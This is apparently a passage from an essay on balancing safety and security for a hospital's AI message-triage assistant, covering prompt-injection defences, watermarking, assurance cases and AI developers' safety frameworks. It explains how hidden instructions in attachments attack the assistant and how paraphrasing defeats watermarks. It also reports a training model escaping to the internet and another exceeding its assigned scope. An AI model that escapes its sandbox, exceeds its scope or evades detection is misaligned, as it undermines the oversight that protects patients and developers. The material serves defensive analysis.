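In the formula's original use, C is the most information a channel can carry reliably, B is the channel's bandwidth, S is signal strength and N is noise. Sun and colleagues treat an AI system as the channel and B as the range of actions it permits. Defences inside the model, such as training it to ignore suspicious text, improve S/N. Because of the logarithm, each further gain in C needs a larger increase in S/N. Raising S/N from 1 to 3 doubles log₂(1 + S/N) from 1 to 2, but doubling it again takes an S/N of 15. Restricting the permitted actions lowers B, which limits everything an attacker can do, however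 the attack is worded.

They rated 15 defences on their own coverage index, and the restrictions scored highest. However, the formula is an analogy, and their measure of B counts the actions open to the agent, not the harm each could do. An assistant with eight permitted actions, one of which is withdrawing alerts, is more dangerous than one with 1,000 harmless actions.

Restrictions also limit legitimate work. Sun and colleagues reply that blocking unauthorised actions can leave more room for authorised ones, which is true as long as the permitted list covers everything patients reasonably ask for. Suppose a patient writes, "Please book the scan in the attached letter, and check that it's safe with my pacemaker." The assistant has to read an outsider's document, open her record and send a reply. An attacker who hides instructions in a letter needs the same three steps, so a rule that forbids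 the combination blocks both the attack and the patient's booking.

The table uses invented figures to show how the hospital might compare its options. Each version receives 1,000 ordinary jobs with attachments and 200 test attacks.

| Version of the assistant | Ordinary jobs finished | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 920 | 70 |
| Model trained to ignore instructions in documents | 900 | 10 |
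| No access to records or replies after opening an attachment | 560 | 0 |
| Separate model reads the attachment and passes on only the clinic, the date and the urgency | 820 | 4 |

Training the model stops 60 attacks, and the model completes 20 fewer jobs. This comparison overstates the protection, because attacks still work one time in 20 and an attacker can keep sending letters until one succeeds.

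The strictest rule stops every attack but leaves staff with 360 extra jobs, which take 18 hours at three minutes each. If there are 1,000 such jobs a day and nurses do the extra work, emergencies will wait longer, and a security measure will cause the harm the first safety goal is meant to prevent.

The last version takes five hours of staff time. An attacker can still get an urgent letter marked routine, but he can't use the letter to reach anyone's record. The hospital could prevent most of this mislabeling by having a person confirm the urgency of every letter from an unfamiliar sender. This version seems the best of the four for the hospital, though with other figures a different one could be best.

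A supplier's claim to stop 99 per cent of attacks means little unless the supplier also reports how many jobs the assistant finishes, because an assistant that does nothing would stop every attack. The hospital should ask for the number of jobs finished with and without the defence, and while an attack is under way, since an attack can prevent a job from being finished without stealing anything. Whoever writes the test attacks should know how the defence works, because a real attacker may know this too.

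### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise AI-made content. In one common method for text, a secret rule marks about half of the possible next words as "green" at each step, and the model chooses green words more often than it otherwise would. About half the words in ordinary writing are green. A 200-word passage with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

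This works well against careless users, such as a student who pastes in an essay unchanged, and it lets a website label machine-written articles whose authors forgot to say so. A determined user can evade it. If he rewrites half of the 200 words, about 120 will be green, which is only 2.8 standard deviations above the expected number. A detector that requires four, to avoid accusing innocent writers, will miss the text. He can also have the model put a symbol after every word and then delete the symbols, which breaks the pattern because the rule depends on the preceding word.

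Better engineering may not solve this. Qi and colleagues point out that, in theory, every watermarked text has an unmarked equivalent with the same meaning, and an attacker who knows enough about the system can find it. They think this confuses policy, because lawmakers write rules that suit careless users and expect them to work against attackers too.

Hospital patients should know when a machine wrote a reply, and a plain sentence at the top is a better way to tell them than a watermark. Many of the assistant's replies are also too short for a watermark to be detected reliably. In a 20-word reply with 14 green words (the words the watermark favors), the excess is only 1.8 standard deviations, which could be chance.

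In the hostile case, someone forges a referral letter. A missing watermark doesn't show that a doctor wrote the letter, and a watermark doesn't prove forgery because an honest surgery may use AI to draft its letters. The hospital needs to know who sent the letter, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Each surgery could attach a keyed code, as Alice did in her messages to Bob.

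## Settling conflicts and recording the decision

Several entries in the hospital's table are marked "conflicting", and someone has to decide what to do about each of them. Ranking one goal above the other should usually be the last option, because the hospital then gives up part of whatever it ranks lower.

### Redesign, separate, then rank

Nigam and colleagues write that engineers can settle a conflict by finding another mechanism or by putting either safety or security first. The hospital can also keep both goals but apply them to different users, functions or times. It should try the remedies in the order of this table, which matches each remedy to a conflict from earlier sections.

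| Remedy | Conflict | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | A locked account keeps out a patient with chest pain | Anyone can write to a nurse without logging in, and the reply reveals nothing from the records |
| Redesign | The developer wants to detect misuse, and the hospital wants few people to hold its messages | The hospital keeps the logs in its own cloud, and automated scans read them there |
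| Separate by user | A technician and a criminal ask the same question about malware | The developer answers people whose identity it has checked |
| Separate by function | An attachment contains hidden instructions, but nurses need the alerts | The hospital cuts off records and replies and keeps the alerts |
| Separate by time | A doctor needs the record of an unconscious man | The system opens it for an hour and tells the privacy officer |
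| Rank | A new model resists hidden instructions but misses twice as many emergencies | The hospital keeps the old model and accepts that more attacks will work |

Redesign is easiest early in development. Nigam and colleagues observe that teams often bring safety and security together late, when fewer solutions are left.

Several redesigns may also be possible. The hospital could stop locking accounts, but then a program that tries one password a second could test the 10,000 most common passwords in under three hours, which puts the records at risk. Letting people write without logging in is the better repair because it exposes only the nurses' queue to more junk, which the hospital has already planned for.

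Separating goals by time often means relaxing one of them for a while, and engineers can decide in advance how far. Almohammadi and colleagues suggest weakening a goal when the risk is moderate, and dropping it and calling a person when the risk is critical. In their elderly-care example, a resident takes 15 seconds to answer a medication prompt instead of the expected 5. Their index of how badly things are going is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five. The usual threshold for acting cautiously is 0.6, but they suggest 0.4 for life-critical uses. With the lower threshold, the agent would have changed its behaviour by the fifth prompt. Similarly, the hospital could allow a day instead of an hour to answer booking requests during an attack, but allow no extra time for emergencies.

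### Four ranking rules and their exceptions

Industrial operators commonly put people's safety first, as in NIST's rule against security measures that impair safety. This works when the choice is between an injury and a lost file, but not when people could get hurt either way. Suppose a man asks an AI system for his former wife's address, saying that she has collapsed and he needs it for the ambulance. Refusing could kill her if he is telling the truth, but answering could kill her if he is the violent partner she is hiding from. A nurse can send an ambulance to the address on record without telling him what it is, so changing the procedure works better here than ranking one goal above the other.

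IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, gives priority to essential functions, which protect health, safety and the environment and keep the equipment available. A security measure must not harm these functions unless a risk assessment supports it. For example, an account that operators need for an essential function must not lock, even temporarily. At the hospital, the emergency alerts are essential, unlike the bookings. The rule fails when an intruder controls the alerts, because he can withdraw selected ones while the screen looks normal and nurses still trust it. The hospital is then safer switching the alerts off and reading the queue. The standard's exception allows this if somebody can assess the risk in minutes.

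IEC TR 63069, a technical report on combining safety and security in industry, recommends that security measures protect the safety functions, that safety measures not weaken security, and that neither interfere with the other. Safety engineers can then assess their own functions on the assumption that the security measures work. OpenAI's tests in July 2026 show the danger of that assumption. Testing models with reduced refusals was acceptable only if the isolated environment held, and it didn't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone. The principles also don't help when both goals cannot be met at once, as with the fire door when nobody has authenticated.

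Tallam argues for putting security first because every other property depends on it. An attacker who can alter the data, the model or the logs can undo a safety measure and hide the change. Tallam therefore proposes securing the data, model and infrastructure first, then adding safety mechanisms, then continuing to improve both. Tallam works for a security company, which has a commercial interest in this order, but the argument about attackers is sound. Safety engineers have a similar slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Zhao explains that a security problem can defeat a safety argument, but warns against reading the slogan as a claim that safety and security are the same.

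A secure system can still do harm without an attacker, as when the assistant misfiles a heart attack or tells the separated husband where his wife will be. The order of Tallam's phases is also a problem, because the first includes training the model against attacks, which often makes it worse at its ordinary work. A hospital that left safety until the second phase might discover only then that this training had made its model miss more emergencies.

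Nigam and colleagues start instead with a safety assessment. Security engineers work out how an attacker could cause each hazard in it, choose countermeasures, and pass these back to the safety team to check for new dangers. The teams repeat this until the remaining risk is acceptable. This way, security engineers know from the start which failures would hurt people. Nigam and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an airbag but had not yet tried it on a large project.

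"Essential functions first" is the best default for the hospital because it specifies what has to keep working and allows exceptions. Whichever rule it uses, the hospital still needs to estimate how many people each choice could hurt, and how badly.

### Who decides

The safety lead and the security lead should describe the options and the downsides of each. Neither should make the final choice, because each answers for only one of the lists. Someone who is responsible for patients and can fund either side, such as the medical director, should decide. The software firm can accept a risk to its own income but not one to patients.

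Patients bear most of the risk that remains after the safeguards, but they will rarely be present when decisions are made. The hospital can ask a patients' group beforehand about the choices that are likely to come up, such as whether patients would accept slower replies in exchange for tighter control of their records. During an incident there is no time to consult them, so the nurse in charge can act within limits set in advance, and the medical director on call signs off on anything beyond them.

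AI companies face the same question on a larger scale. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders who accept the risk are therefore also responsible for the company's growth. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports on a lawsuit, filed in November 2026, in which California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed above safety. No court has tested that claim yet, but the leaders' conflict of interest exists whatever a court decides, and it is a good reason to have outsiders check the evidence.

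### An assurance case for keeping the alerts on

An assurance case is a written argument that a particular claim about a system is true. It sets out the claim, the reasoning, the evidence and the objections that could defeat it, called defeaters. Zhao stresses that the claim should name the system, its boundary and the risk in question, so "the assistant is safe" is too vague.

While the hospital spends four hours investigating the hidden instructions in an attachment, two nurses are free to help. The figures are illustrative, as before.

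| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next four hours, patients with emergencies are at less risk with the assistant's alerts on than with the assistant off |
| Argument | The instructions need records and a way to send them out, and the hospital has cut off both. The assistant no longer opens attachments and cannot withdraw alerts. With it off, two nurses could read only 58 per cent of the messages |
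| Evidence | A log shows when the connections closed. The assistant flagged 49 of 50 old emergency messages after the attack |
| Objection 1 | An intruder may control the servers. The firm has checked the logins and found only its own staff |
| Objection 2 | The instructions may have damaged the sorting in general. The 50 messages make this unlikely |
| Objection 3 | The instructions may affect only one patient's messages, which the 50 would not reveal. This stays open |
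| Residual risk | About 0.2 missed emergencies in four hours, plus the risk in objection 3. The medical director on call accepts it until 6 p.m. |

From one miss in 50, the hospital can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the assistant misses fewer than about 9 per cent of emergencies. That is too weak to prove that the assistant meets the hospital's monthly limit of one miss in 1,500, but it is enough here, because the nurses would do better only if the assistant missed more than 42 per cent. The hospital can partly answer the third objection by having a nurse read every message from patients it has marked as being at risk from someone else.

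According to British government guidance that Zhao cites, a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. The safety case here makes a claim about patients' safety, but it includes two security objections, an intruder and a targeted attack.

Nigam and colleagues also describe a way to score such an argument by counting objections. If reviewers have found 60 and answered 25, belief in the claim is 0.40, disbelief is 0.56 and uncertainty is 0.03. Answering 20 more raises belief to 0.73. These figures match a formula in which belief is the number of objections answered divided by two more than the total. The hospital's case has two answers to three objections, so belief is 2/5, or 0.40, and uncertainty is also 0.40 because there are so few objections. The score is easy to inflate. Someone who adds 20 trivial objections and answers them all raises it to 22/25, or 0.88, without making any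 patient safer, so the medical director can learn more from the open objection than from the score.

### Measuring both sides

A decision record should state the harm each safeguard stops and the legitimate use it blocks. For example, suppose the hospital receives 600 hoax emergencies and 1,500 real ones in 30 days (illustrative figures) and is considering a filter that discards the hoaxes.

| Setting | Hoaxes stopped | Real emergencies discarded |
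|---|---|---|
| Strict | 540 | 30 |
| Loose | 360 | 3 |

The second column shows that both settings break the hospital's limit of one unread emergency in 30 days. A supplier who reported only the first column would sell the strict setting as 90 per cent effective. At half a minute per message, the strict filter saves the nurses only nine minutes a day, and it leaves one emergency a day unread. The hospital should therefore change the design and have a nurse read the suspected hoaxes instead of discarding them. It should also measure again with thousands of hoaxes an hour, since a filter that saves nine minutes on a normal day might keep the whole service running during an attack.

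Developers often publish the first column. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences against people who train their own models on the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The success rate of the company's test attacks fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer would also want to know how many honest requests the new defences block. Safeguards cost money too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

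### What AI developers require of themselves

The companies that build the most capable models publish frameworks for deciding when to hold a model back. Most of these frameworks separate release safeguards, which limit what users can do with a model, from security safeguards, which keep the model from being stolen or escaping. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

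OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, has a separate section for each kind of safeguard. Under the release section, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further measures reduce it. OpenAI also records why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The security section lists controls such as encrypting the weights, requiring several people to approve access to them, and restricting running models' network connections. The framework grades capabilities in three tiers but doesn't tie the security controls to the tiers, so a reader can't tell how much harder a top-tier model would be to steal.

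The framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A misfiled message at one hospital would cause far less harm, so the hospital still has to set its own conditions for switching the assistant off.

OpenAI has stopped work several times in 2026:

- In August it paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company released Astra in September with extra safeguards.
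- On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.
- It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was given.

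GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that such requirements work, because the tests stopped a model before it reached the public. The September pause came only after a model had got out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had kept a few connections for jobs such as logging and authentication. OpenAI then had its own agents attack these services, and they found flaws in almost all of them. The company now trains its strongest models without internet access, which is a redesign in the sense used above. ITHome reports that OpenAI also built a control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

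Since September, OpenAI has also said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases (assurance cases about safety) an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. Four outside organisations are to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will test claims that could appear in a safety case, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

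These checks also conflict with confidentiality. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. That criticism seems fair, although telling readers that something is missing is much better than saying nothing.

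Pauses also cost money, and a company bears the cost alone if its rivals carry on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that companies' policies share. Anthropic had committed to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version of its policy drops this commitment when the company has no significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if one company paused alone, a less careful one could take the lead. But if every developer made its pause depend on its rivals, none would stop during a close race.

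Anthropic has still slowed down at times. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the company delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and that the delay was unrelated to any incident. OpenAI says it lost ground during its own pause, without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Its leaders now propose shared standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards are adequate before crossing a set capability threshold, but they don't say who would enforce the standards. They would base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist concedes is hard to compare between companies.

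### When to reopen a decision

OpenAI will update its report on a model if further training changes what the model can do, if new connections to its systems raise the risk, or if a serious incident occurs. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The hospital shouldn't copy that exception, because it may keep using the old model long after the new one is released.

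The hospital's record should list the events that reopen each decision:

- The developer replaces the model, or the software firm gives the assistant a new tool.
- Somebody gets past a safeguard, whether at this hospital or at another customer of the same supplier.
- The conditions in the record change, for instance because a clinic opens or the night shift loses a nurse.
- The date on which the acceptance of risk expires has passed.
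- Three emergencies in 30 days go unread for more than ten minutes.

The last item reopens the decision at three misses in 30 days, although the limit is one, because a system that averages exactly one will often exceed it by chance. Reopening the decision each time would wear out the people who have to do it, but the hospital should still look into every miss. A system that averages one will have three or more in about 8 per cent of periods, or about once a year. If the true average rose to four, the rule would catch it within the first 30 days about three times in four.

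A team can reopen a decision without starting again. Nigam and colleagues want small changes to a system to require only small changes to its assessments. If the software firm adds a check on attachments, the safety team has to ask whether the check could delay the response to a real emergency, but it can leave the decision about logins alone. A serious finding should still count heavily. In Nigam and colleagues' scoring example, an unacceptable security risk cuts belief in a safety argument from 0.70 to 0.23 and raises disbelief from 0.20 to about 0.73. If the firm found at 3 p.m. that an outsider had logged in to the hospital's servers, the medical director should withdraw the acceptance at once instead of waiting until 6 p.m.
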